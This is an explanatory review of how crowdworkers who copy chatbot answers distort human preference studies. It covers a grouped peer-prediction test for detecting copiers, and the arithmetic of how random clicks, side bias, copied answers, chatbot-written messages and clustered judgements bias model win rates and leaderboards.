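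Researchers can also check whether workers copy text out of the task. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labelled social media posts. The site flagged anyone who selected and copied a post's text, and the researchers excluded the flagged labels. But a worker who photographs the screen leaves no such record, leaving only the pattern of their choices across many pairs as evidence.

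### Why agreement with other workers rewards copying

Distrusting workers who often disagree with everyone else can favour those who copy a chatbot, because LLMs often pick the popular answer. Suppose 70% of honest workers prefer the first of two replies. Two honest workers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a worker whose chatbot picks the first reply will agree with an honest worker 70% of the time. The worker who copied will therefore look more reliable than those who gave their own opinion.

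If the chatbot picks the second reply, the copier agrees with only 30% of honest workers. Copiers therefore have higher average agreement than honest workers only if their chatbot picks the majority's choice more often than individual workers do. That was true of the LLM judge in Bamberger and colleagues' study of persuasive arguments. They compared the LLM with one worker at a time, and in 84.1% of comparisons the LLM agreed with the remaining workers at least as often as that worker did.

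Workers who copy a chatbot's choices also agree with one another, even if they use different chatbots. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compared emotional-support systems, pairs of LLM judges gave the same verdict 66–76% of the time, counting ties. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed 78% of the time on average. People agreed only 56–58% of the time in Bamberger and colleagues' study and in AttuneBench, although they were judging different material from the LLMs.

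Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent opinion a group of LLMs provides. Nine LLMs from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of replies in which one reply was known to be better. If r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.44, so the nine LLMs were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two votes. Adding more LLMs hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, also found about two effective votes, using 32 LLMs and questions about what follows from a short text. On similar questions, Kohli estimated that groups of people were worth roughly twice as many votes as the nine LLMs.

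These calculations concern errors on questions with a known answer, so they apply only loosely to matters of taste. But they suggest that nine workers who each consult a different chatbot could appear to form a consensus while providing little more information than two independent opinions.

Overall agreement may also fail to reveal a worker who copies an LLM's answers. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one person at a time with an LLM and measured how the group's agreement changed. Agreement was statistically equivalent before and after the replacement for film ratings, but the researchers could not establish equivalence for judgements of political claims.

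LLMs don't always agree, however. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight LLMs compare replies that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Agreement was low, and even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the replies swapped places. It is therefore hardest to tell copied LLM answers from genuine consensus when the replies differ enough for LLMs to choose consistently.

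### Grouping pairs by the LLM's answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this problem. It extends *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's, without needing the right answer. The test checks whether two workers' answers have anything in common beyond what an LLM would have said.

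The researcher does the following:

1. Ask an LLM to judge the same pairs as the workers, and group the pairs by its answer.
2. For each pair a worker judged, pick another worker at random who judged it too. Add one point if they agree.
3. Compare the first worker's answer with the other worker's answer to a different pair from the same group. Subtract one point if those agree.
4. Average the points within each group, then combine the groups, giving more weight to the LLM's more common answers.

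With two possible answers, a worker's expected score within a group is

P(agree on the same pair) − P(agree on different pairs)

Suppose that, on pairs where the researcher's LLM outputs A, honest workers each choose A 60% of the time, and two honest workers both choose A 42% of the time. They then both choose B 22% of the time, so they agree on 64% of shared pairs. If one worker's answer on one of these pairs is compared with the other's answer on a different one, the answers match only by chance, which happens 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. Their score is 0.64 − 0.52, or 0.12.

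Copiers each choose A only 95% of the time, because a chatbot sometimes gives them a different answer from the one it gave the researcher. If these differences are independent, two copiers agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. That rate is the same whether they judge the same pair or different pairs, so they score 0.

| Workers compared | Agree on the same pair | Agree on different pairs | Score |
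|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 64% | 52% | 0.12 |
| Two copiers | 90.5% | 90.5% | 0 |
| One of each | 59% | 59% | 0 |

If 20% of a crowd were copiers, a copier would agree with a random colleague about 65% of the time, while an honest worker would do so about 63% of the time, so copiers would rank higher on plain agreement. On the grouped score, honest workers would get about 0.10 and copiers would get 0.

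Subtracting agreement on different pairs prevents workers from getting a high score by always giving a common answer. If only 5% of comments in a dataset are toxic, someone who always clicks "not toxic" will agree with careful workers on about 95% of comments. But their answers will match careful workers' answers to unrelated comments just as often, so they will score 0.

The grouping is needed because the subtraction alone doesn't expose copiers. Suppose the LLM chooses A on half the pairs and B on the rest, with the same percentages reversed for B. Without grouping, any two workers would agree on unrelated pairs 50% of the time. Two copiers would score 0.905 − 0.50, or about 0.41, while two honest workers would score 0.14. Copiers score higher because their answers follow the LLM's from pair to pair. Within a group the LLM's answer is constant, so this advantage disappears.

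The method also works with more than two possible answers. It then counts two answers as agreeing if workers give them to the same pair more often than chance would predict. On a five-point scale, "A clearly better" and "A slightly better" might count as agreement, depending on the data.

A worker who copies only some of the time loses only part of the score. In the example, someone who copies answers for a random half of the pairs would have an expected score of 0.06 when compared with honest workers. Someone who copies a tenth would have an expected score of 0.108 and be almost impossible to distinguish from an honest worker.

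Copying an LLM is only one possible cause of a low score. Workers who click at random also score 0, as do those who always click left when the researcher has randomised the sides. Counting how often a worker gives the LLM's answer helps to tell copiers from the others, since the copiers in the example match it 95% of the time and a guesser would match it about 50%. However, a worker who always picks the longer reply could get a good score, because many honest workers also prefer longer replies.

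### The test on preference data

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons of LLM answers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses the dataset, reports that two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with graduate degrees in a relevant subject judged each comparison. The 227 people in the pool all came from Prolific and judged about 180 comparisons each on average.

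Nobody knew which of these workers, if any, had used an LLM. The researchers therefore treated all the original judgements as honest and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters always gave an LLM's answer, some answered at random in proportion to how common each answer was, and some gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd, in varying combinations.

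The researchers measured performance by AUC (also called AUROC, as used for text detectors), which here is the chance that a random honest worker scores higher than a random cheater. When the LLM cheaters copied GPT-4, the grouped score had an average AUC of 0.85, while the four alternatives averaged between 0.65 and 0.70.

The alternatives sometimes did much worse than their averages. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, each of them had an AUC of 0.45 or lower, which means they tended to rank cheaters above honest workers. The equivalent figure for the grouped score was 0.77. This reliability is useful because researchers seldom know what mixture of copiers and guessers a study has attracted.

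The advantage depended on which model the cheaters copied (table of average AUCs on the preference data). "Agreement against the LLM" counts how often two workers agree on an answer the LLM did not give. Dawid-Skene is an older method that estimates each worker's error rate from everyone's answers.

| LLM copied | Plain agreement | Subtraction without grouping | Agreement against the LLM | Dawid-Skene | Grouped score |
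|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Dawid-Skene did at least as well for every model except GPT-4. This is probably because the other four models were weaker and their answers differed more from people's, so workers who copied them looked like ordinary bad workers. GPT-4's answers were close enough to people's for copiers to blend in. Before grouping, GPT-4's answers were more strongly related to people's than two experts' answers were to each other. Workers now have access to models far stronger than GPT-4, so the GPT-4 row is probably the most relevant.

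The gain was also smaller on other kinds of task. In the same test on MTurk workers' labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the grouped score beat the best alternative by only 0.01 to 0.02 with GPT-4 cheaters.

An AUC of 0.85 is too low to identify individual cheaters when cheating is rare. Suppose the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches half the cheaters would then flag about 7% of honest workers. In a study of 1,000 workers with ten cheaters, it would catch five cheaters and flag about 70 honest workers. In one of the researchers' simulations, honest workers scored higher on average than every type of cheater, but some honest workers scored below the cheaters' average. The researchers suggest that these workers may have judged unusually hard pairs or been undetected cheaters in the original data.

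### The assumptions the data rejected

The worked example gave copiers a score of exactly 0 because it assumed that their departures from the researcher's LLM were random. The method's strongest guarantee, that no way of using an LLM could score noticeably better than honest work, needs a similar assumption. Once the researcher knows their own LLM's answer, a copier's answer must reveal almost nothing more about what another copier or an honest worker will say.

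Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked this by running each LLM three times on every question, with two runs standing in for copiers and one for the researcher. Neither part of the assumption held in their data, because even after grouping, the copiers' answers were related to each other and to people's answers.

This can happen because an LLM answers more consistently on some pairs than others. Suppose that in the group where the researcher's LLM chose A, it would always choose A on 90% of the pairs and would choose A half the time on the other 10%. Copiers still choose A 95% of the time overall. But they agree on 95% of shared pairs (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), compared with 90.5% of unrelated ones, so they score 0.045 instead of 0.

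LLMs also tend to disagree with one another on the same items that divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. The LLMs disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students. If this is true of preferences too, a copier will tend to differ from the researcher's LLM on pairs that also split honest workers, and will gain some points from those differences.

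The method has a weaker guarantee that covers only what the researchers call *naive strategies*, in which a worker answers some pairs honestly and copies or guesses on the rest, without mixing the two on any single pair. This guarantee requires only that, after grouping, two honest workers have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and an honest worker, do.

This held in every test where the copiers and the researcher used the same model, except the one with GPT-4 on the preference data, which also produced the 0.85. In that test, the measure of what two workers had in common after grouping was 0.256 for two copiers and 0.225 for two people. The method probably still worked because LLM cheaters never made up more than a fifth of the crowd, so the procedure mostly compared them with other kinds of worker. If most workers in a study copied the same strong model, they could outscore the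 honest ones.

The weaker guarantee also does not cover a worker who reads both replies, forms an opinion and then lets a chatbot change it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues constructed an example in which workers who combined their own view with an LLM's scored higher than honest workers. They consider such strategies complex and impractical. That may well be true of deliberately combining answers to beat the score, but workers can also be swayed by advice without intending to. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggestions adopted many of them without any plan to cheat. A worker who asks a chatbot only about close calls would produce a similar mixture of their own judgements and the LLM's.

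### Guessing which LLM workers used

The researcher has to group the pairs using answers from an LLM similar to the one the workers copied. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues grouped them with a different model, the copiers' answers often remained much more strongly related to people's answers than random clicks would be, because the grouping had removed only part of what the copiers got from their chatbot.

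If the researcher suspects workers of using any of several LLMs, the paper suggests calculating each worker's score separately using each LLM's answers and keeping the lowest. An honest worker should score reasonably well every time, whereas a copier should score badly when the calculation uses answers from the model they copied. This worked well when simulated cheaters chose at random between two LLMs and the researcher had answers from both. The test did not include a model the researcher had overlooked. Keeping the lowest of many scores also gives an honest worker more chances to score badly by luck.

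The paper argues that cheaters who each use a different LLM are less of a concern, because their answers won't match and older methods will detect them. Kohli's results cast doubt on this for newer models. LLMs from the same developer made only slightly more similar errors than LLMs from different developers, and on one set of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair. This similarity may also help researchers, who could partly substitute one popular chatbot for another when checking for LLM help. But the low agreement found by Ai and colleagues shows that researchers can't rely on this when the replies being compared are nearly identical.

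The researcher should also prompt the chatbot as a worker would. Zhang, Pang and colleagues gave their LLMs detailed instructions to be impartial, ignore length and avoid favouring a position. A worker in a hurry is more likely to paste both replies and type "which is better?" Collecting answers for both orders is worthwhile because LLMs sometimes reverse their choice when the replies swap places.

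Cost is a smaller problem because not every question needs LLM answers. In the simulations, LLM answers for half the questions were usually enough for the grouped score to outperform the same subtraction without grouping, and answers for 20% of the questions were sometimes enough.

### Stronger models and honest workers with similar taste

The test used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small models that anyone can download. No one appears to have repeated it with current models, or with real workers known to have copied from an LLM. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate LLMs rather than paid workers, and it mostly leaves collusion between participants to future research. Workers who copy the same chatbot create much the same problem as colluders, even without communicating.

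Better models could weaken the method by predicting more of what honest workers agree on. If an LLM's answer accounted for all the agreement between honest workers, they would score 0 after grouping, just like copiers. Recent models are close to this on some tasks. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and more often than 165 crowdworkers did. But those were classification tasks with written rules, not preference judgements.

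Recent evidence on preferences is more encouraging. In *DSArena*, three 2026 models judged 500 pairs of data analysis reports and matched the human vote only 66–67% of the time. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the LLMs did so 56.7% of the time on average. In 37 comparisons, the LLMs agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The LLMs chose the more correct report 68–78% of the time, while people chose it 40.5% of the time.

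Shared taste of this kind raises the grouped score. Among the pairs where an LLM prefers report A, people who like figures will still tend to agree on which pairs are exceptions. DSArena collected only one human vote per comparison, so its data cannot show how much two people would have agreed.

An honest worker whose preferences match the LLM's choices may still be flagged. Someone who values correctness over figures, and agrees with the LLM on 95% of pairs without consulting it, could have the same pattern of choices as a worker who submits the LLM's choices. No analysis of the choices alone can tell the two apart, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as a log showing that the worker copied both replies.

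People with unusual tastes also score near 0, even if they disagree with the LLM, because their answers have little in common with other workers'. This could affect many people, because honest disagreement is common in the same preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that people disagreed about which reply was better in about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences. In a sample of these disagreements, differing preferences about reply length played a part in 38%, and errors in the replies in only 14%. A worker who consistently likes short replies could therefore get a low score for a sincere preference.

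The method works less well when honest workers agree less often. Workers who agree only 53% of the time, like the students in Zhao and colleagues' study, would score no more than about 0.03 after grouping, a quarter of the 0.12 in the example. Separating them from copiers as reliably as in the example would take about 16 times as many pairs, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

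### How many shared pairs it takes

Each comparison contributes +1, 0 or −1 point, so a score based on a few pairs is mostly luck. If the researcher compares each judgement with one other worker's, the percentages in the worked example give a typical random error of about 0.7 / √n in a worker's score, where n is the number of pairs.

With ten pairs, as in the study by de Langis and colleagues, the error would be about 0.22, nearly twice the gap of 0.12 between honest workers and copiers, and the AUC would be only about 0.65. With 180 pairs, roughly what each person judged in MultiPref, the error would fall to 0.05 and the AUC would rise to about 0.95. The simulated cheaters in the actual test were harder to detect than these figures suggest, partly because real workers differ in taste and in the pairs they receive. Comparing each judgement with those of several other workers would reduce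 the error somewhat, but the researcher would have to pay for the extra judgements.

The workers also have to judge the same pairs. A study could arrange this by showing many finished transcripts to several workers each, although 180 multi-turn transcripts would take many hours to read. A live study like HUMAINE cannot, because no two workers judge the same conversations.

Researchers running a live study could also ask workers to judge a set of shared transcripts. If the set was large enough, the results would give some indication of how common copying was among those workers. But someone who uses a chatbot to get through many of other people's conversations may not have used one to judge their own, so a low score on the transcripts would be weak grounds for discarding the live judgement.

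## What bad judgements do to a win rate

Bad judgements distort a win rate most when they favour one model. A fairly small share can make the weaker model win if they lean towards it, while bad judgements that split evenly shrink the stronger model's lead without reversing it.

### Random answers

Suppose careful workers prefer model A at a rate p, and a share r of all judgements are random clicks, half of which go to A. The observed win rate is

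(1 − r)p + r/2

If A's true win rate is 60% and 20% of the answers are random, the measured win rate will average 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 58%. A's lead over 50% falls from ten points to eight.

The larger effect is on sample size. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting the true lead takes 263 judgements and detecting the reduced one takes 411. The required number grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r)², where r is the share of random answers. This factor is 1.11 when 5% of answers are random, about 1.56 at 20%, and 2.04 at 30%. If researchers could identify the guessers and remove them, 329 judgements would be enough, because 80% of 329 is 263, so a random answer is worse than a missing one.

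Random answers also shrink the difference between the two models' Bradley-Terry scores, from ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.405, to ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.323. Larger differences shrink proportionally more, because with 20% random answers no model can win more than 90% of judgements. A model with a true win rate of 90% will appear to win 82%, and its score advantage will fall by 31%, from 2.20 to 1.52.

This uneven shrinkage also makes the scores inconsistent with one another. Bakshi and colleagues explain that differences in Bradley-Terry scores should add up along a chain of models. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90% of the time. With 20% random answers, the first two win rates both fall to 70%, which would imply 84.5% for A against C. The observed rate will be 82%, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly.

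A tie button doesn't change the formula if ties count as half a win, because someone who clicks all three buttons equally often still gives each model half the credit. Dropping ties can give guessers more influence. On HUMAINE's question about trust, 65% of answers were ties. If 10% of workers answering such a question chose among the three buttons at random, they would supply about 17% of the judgements left after dropping ties.

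### Choosing by side or by length

If a study randomises left and right placement, always clicking left affects the average win rate in the same way as random clicking. The split doesn't have to be exactly even. If A's true win rate is 48%, 10% of judgements are automatic left clicks, and A is on the left in 520 of 1,000 comparisons, the expected result is 48.4%, compared with 48.2% for an even split.

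If A is always on the left, every automatic left click is a vote for A. With a share s of such clicks, the observed rate is

(1 − s)p + s

In the same example, this gives 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.10, or 53.2%. The worse model wins because of the layout.

The table compares these habits with always choosing the longer reply and with copying from a chatbot. In each case A's true win rate is 48%, and 10% of the judgements are bad.

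| How workers make the bad judgements | Share of them that favour A | A's observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Click at random | 50% | 48.2% |
| Always choose left, with sides randomised | 50% | 48.2% |
| Always choose left, with A always on the left | 100% | 53.2% |
| Always choose the longer reply, which is A's in 80% of pairs | 80% | 51.2% |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers A in 70% of pairs | 70% | 50.2% |

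### Copying a chatbot's choice

If a share c of workers copy an LLM that prefers A at a rate q, the observed win rate is

(1 − c)p + cq

With p = 0.48, q = 0.70 and c = 0.10, A's measured win rate is 0.432 + 0.070 = 0.502. People slightly prefer B, but the study reports a slight preference for A.

Copying moves the win rate by c(q − p), so its effect depends on both how many workers copy and how far the chatbot's preferences are from people's. In this example, A appears to win once copying exceeds (0.50 − 0.48) / (0.70 − 0.48), or about 9% of judgements.

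Sehgal and colleagues found that the overall rate of ChatGPT assistance on Prolific was about 1%. At that rate, the result would be 48.2%. Copying 1% of judgements can't move a win rate by more than one percentage point, even if the chatbot always chooses the same model. With q at 70%, it would change the winner only if A's true win rate was already above about 49.8%, so it is a minor problem for most comparisons.

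Copying can also exaggerate a real lead. For the short stories described earlier, the students preferred the reasoning models 55.2% of the time, while the LLM judge chose them 98.3% of the time. If 10% of the judgements had come from the LLM judge, the reported win rate would have been 59.5%.

### Why more judgements do not help

Collecting more data reduces random error but not the shift caused by copying. In the example where copying raises A's win rate from 48% to 50.2%, 1,000 judgements give a margin of error of about three points each way, so the interval around 50.2% still includes the true value of 48%. With 100,000 judgements, the margin is about 0.3 points and the interval excludes it. The larger sample also raises the chance that A wrongly comes out ahead from about 55% to 90%, and the narrower interval makes the result look more reliable.

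The extra data would help if the only bad answers were random. The estimate would settle at 58% instead of 60%, so the right winner would still lead, but by too little. A researcher who knew the share of random answers could work back to 60%, but that share usually has to be estimated from a model of the workers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to workers under stress. They argue that if stressful conditions pushed many workers' preferences in the same direction, no amount of averaging would remove the shift, even if the workers judged independently. They propose ways to test for this effect but don't show that it occurs.

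### How LLM judges' preferences differ from people's

A researcher can't observe q directly without knowing who copied and from which model. Studies of LLM judges give some idea of its likely direction.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 LLM judges with trained human annotators on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. The annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and took about 12 minutes per pair. The LLMs chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the annotators. On overall quality, the two groups hardly differed when the replies were within 25% of each other in length, but the LLMs chose the longer reply 9.1 percentage points more often when it was at least twice as long as the other.

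Longer replies also tend to contain more information, so this gap may not be a preference for length itself. Still, copying is a greater risk when a study compares a wordy model with a brief one than when both models write similar amounts. Limiting reply length, as PRISM did, would reduce this risk.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges chose the longer of two news summaries about 74% of the time, though the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The paper doesn't report how often people chose the longer summary in the same pairs, so we can't tell from the 74% how far a crowdworker who copied an LLM's choices would shift the win rate.

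The preference for length also varies between LLM judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges favoured longer replies and the fourth, Skywork, did not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias depended on the model family. It also warns that LLM judges' style preferences could disadvantage models that use less formatting.

LLM judges also tend to favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge one another's replies, with no model judging its own. A simple comparison of each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others suggested that Qwen favoured its own family by 16.0 points and that Yi had no such preference.

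However, this comparison doesn't separate favouritism from quality, because Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's were the worst. The researchers kept the replies fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's replies got 7.6 points more support from the Qwen judge than from the other judges, and Yi's replies got 7.6 points more from the Yi judge. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. Wording from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, which statistically accounted for much of the effect but doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

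Mikhailov and colleagues found that in nine of 12 pairings between a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's replies by 5.2 to 11.0 points. Exceptions included a Llama judge that slightly disfavoured its own replies.

In a preference study, this favouritism would affect only the judgements that workers copied from a chatbot. If 10% of workers copied from a chatbot in model A's family, a 6.7-point preference for A would add about 0.7 points to its win rate. That is too little to matter in most studies, but enough to affect a close comparison between a company's model and a competitor's.

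There is less direct evidence on how LLMs and people weigh the content of a reply. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) estimated that if two replies differed only in the number of severe errors, people would choose the one with fewer errors 62.9% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76.2% of the time. But GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, which probably made it look more sensitive to them than it would have with an independent list. The paper also found that people disliked replies in which a model admitted its limits.

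*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs added explicit reasoning and structure when asked for answers that would attract more votes on sites such as Reddit and Quora. Votes on real answers were more strongly associated with emotion and memorable expression. The study looked at how LLMs write, so it is only indirect evidence about how they judge, but it fits DSArena's finding that LLMs more often chose the correct report while people preferred the one with more figures.

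Using different chatbots doesn't cancel out their biases. The five best chatbot judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (kappa 0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's. Each comparison had only one human label, though a reviewer checked it, so some of these disagreements may reflect one annotator's taste.

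LLM judges also declared far fewer ties than people did. In more than half of the cases where all five LLM judges disagreed with the annotator, they picked a winner and the annotator called a tie. Answers copied from a chatbot therefore gain weight when researchers drop ties. If 65% of honest answers are ties and chatbots never declare one, the 10% of workers who copy will supply about 24% of the remaining judgements.

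Randomising the sides protects better against some chatbots than others. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two replies swapped places, so much of the effect of workers copying those judges would cancel out. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 83–87% of their verdicts in PRIMEAPE, while the weakest judges kept fewer than half. Copying stronger chatbots may therefore shift a win rate more, because more of their choices depend on the replies rather than their order.

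### When a chatbot writes the worker's messages

When a chatbot writes a worker's messages, an honest choice still records a real preference, but between different conversations. If people prefer A at a rate p in conversations they write themselves and at a rate h in conversations written by a chatbot, and a share m of conversations are of the second kind, the observed rate is

(1 − m)p + mh

Suppose A wins 48% of the conversations that people write and 60% of those that a chatbot writes. If a chatbot writes 20% of the conversations, A's overall win rate will be 50.4%, even though every choice is sincere.

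Nobody appears to have measured h for crowdworkers. The nearest evidence comes from simulated users, which are LLMs that play a person talking to a chatbot. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the tasks behind 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six simulators were general-purpose LLMs, with averages from 309 to 2,102 words. The seventh, trained to imitate real users' messages, averaged 90.

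Most of the simulated users also made fewer language errors and tended to give more positive feedback and more background about themselves. The researchers conclude that these users are easier to talk to, so tests that rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are. In a pairwise study, this could hide a real difference between the models. A model that is good at interpreting short, vague requests has less chance to show it when both models receive the same long, complete instructions.

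Models may also reply differently when a chatbot writes the messages. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the *PRISM-X* participants, an LLM grader rated its messages 2.27 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for the real participants' messages. The models' replies to GPT-4o were more specific, more opinionated and more flattering. A worker who uses a chatbot to write messages may therefore judge replies that the models would not have given to the worker's own questions.

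LLMs can also differ from people in how they react to being contradicted. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had LLMs write the user's next message in real conversations where a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users who replied argued back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% of the time after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator argued back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted much more like people. If workers use chatbots to compare a frank model with an agreeable one, the effect on the win rate might therefore depend on which chatbot they use.

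Simulated users can make a system look better or worse than real users do. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who worked with AI agents on customer service tasks. The simulated users made the agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The study measured task success rather than preference, but it suggests that a correction based on one kind of conversation could fail on another.

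A simulated user is an extreme case because it writes every message, with no person choosing or editing them. Workers who ask a chatbot for one opening question will probably distort the conversation much less. Even a simulated user didn't always change the ranking in *PRISM-X*. When GPT-4o held the conversations and chose the winners, the four models finished in the same order as with people. When GPT-4o ranked transcripts of people's own conversations, it swapped the top two models, which people had also found hard to separate.

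The match on individual choices was much poorer. GPT-4o chose the participant's favourite model in 32.3% of cases when it held its own conversations and 40.1% when it read the participant's, compared with 25% for random choice. Participants were not fully consistent either, ranking their highest-rated model first only 68.8% of the time. Large differences between models can therefore remain visible despite a good deal of LLM involvement, even when most individual judgements are wrong.

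### Many judgements from few workers

A study can also look more precise than it is when each worker makes many judgements. Suppose 50 workers each judge 20 pairs. A worker who likes short replies will tend to choose the model that writes them, so that worker's 20 choices contain less information about the general public than 20 choices by different people.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation in judgements that comes from differences between workers. If each worker makes B judgements, the uncertainty (variance) of the win rate is larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor of

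1 + ρ(B − 1)

Survey researchers call this factor the *design effect*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. With ρ = 0.05 and B = 20, the factor is 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.95. Dividing the 1,000 judgements by 1.95, as in the calculation for LLM judges, gives the equivalent of about 513 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of 1.95, from about 3.1 points to 4.3.

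Even a correlation of 0.05 is consistent with quite noticeable differences in taste. If the overall win rate is near 50%, workers' personal rates of choosing A vary with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so many workers would choose A between 39% and 61% of the time. The students' rates on the short stories varied much more, from 36.7% to 80%, though part of that spread was due to chance.

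Asking the same workers for more judgements has limited value. However many pairs one worker judges, the judgements provide no more information than 1/ρ independent ones, which is 20 when ρ is 0.05. Fifty workers can therefore provide at most as much information as 1,000 independent judgements. Having 1,000 workers judge one pair each would avoid any loss from this kind of clustering.

The limit is much lower when the same LLM answers repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had LLMs rate the same item ten times in an answer-verification task. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

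Poor randomisation can also create clustering. Suppose 10% of workers always click left, and the study picks A's side at random for each worker but keeps it there for all 20 pairs. The left clicks still balance out on average, but each of these workers casts all 20 votes for the same model. This alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between judgements from the same worker, so the 1,000 judgements carry only about as much information as 345 independent ones. Randomising the sides separately for each pair prevents this clustering.

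A weak influence shared by the whole study can be more serious than differences between individual workers. Lee calculates that a correlation of 0.0001 between any two judgements raises the number needed to detect a 55% win rate from 1,051 to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of judgements is enough, because they can't give more information than 1,000 independent ones.

Lee found that having several votes on the same prompt added almost no uncertainty on Chatbot Arena, where prompts seldom repeat. Lee grouped votes by prompt, so the check doesn't show whether votes by the same person were correlated. Bakshi and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would in their main dataset, and 1.13 times as much in a newer one. Repeated votes by the same people and differences between prompts may each be part of the reason.

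A researcher doesn't need to know ρ in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for exam questions that come in related groups, and the same calculation works for judgements grouped by worker. For every two judgements by the same worker, the calculation multiplies their differences from the overall average. If workers are consistent in their preferences, these products tend to be positive, and adding them increases the reported uncertainty. This corrects the margin of error but doesn't change the win rate, so it cannot remove the bias from copied answers.

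### Why rankings of close models are fragile

Zhao and colleagues tested how careless voting could affect a whole leaderboard. They took about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. They then recalculated the rankings and tracked three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
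| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and the other down. Random votes don't favour any model, so these moves are probably mostly luck. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. Each figure is a single result, so the table doesn't show how far a model would typically move.

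The rankings were easy to disturb because each model had few votes and a score close to those of many others. Zhao and colleagues note that the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, so they averaged at most about 1,800 votes each. If 180 of a model's 1,800 votes become random, its win rate typically changes by about half a percentage point through chance alone. A change that small can move a model five places only if several others have nearly the same score.

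Ordinary sampling error is more than twice as large, at about 1.2 points for 1,800 careful votes. A new sample of only careful votes could therefore reorder these models at least as much. The simulation is good evidence that ranks in the middle of a crowded leaderboard mean little, but weaker evidence that careless voters are the main reason.

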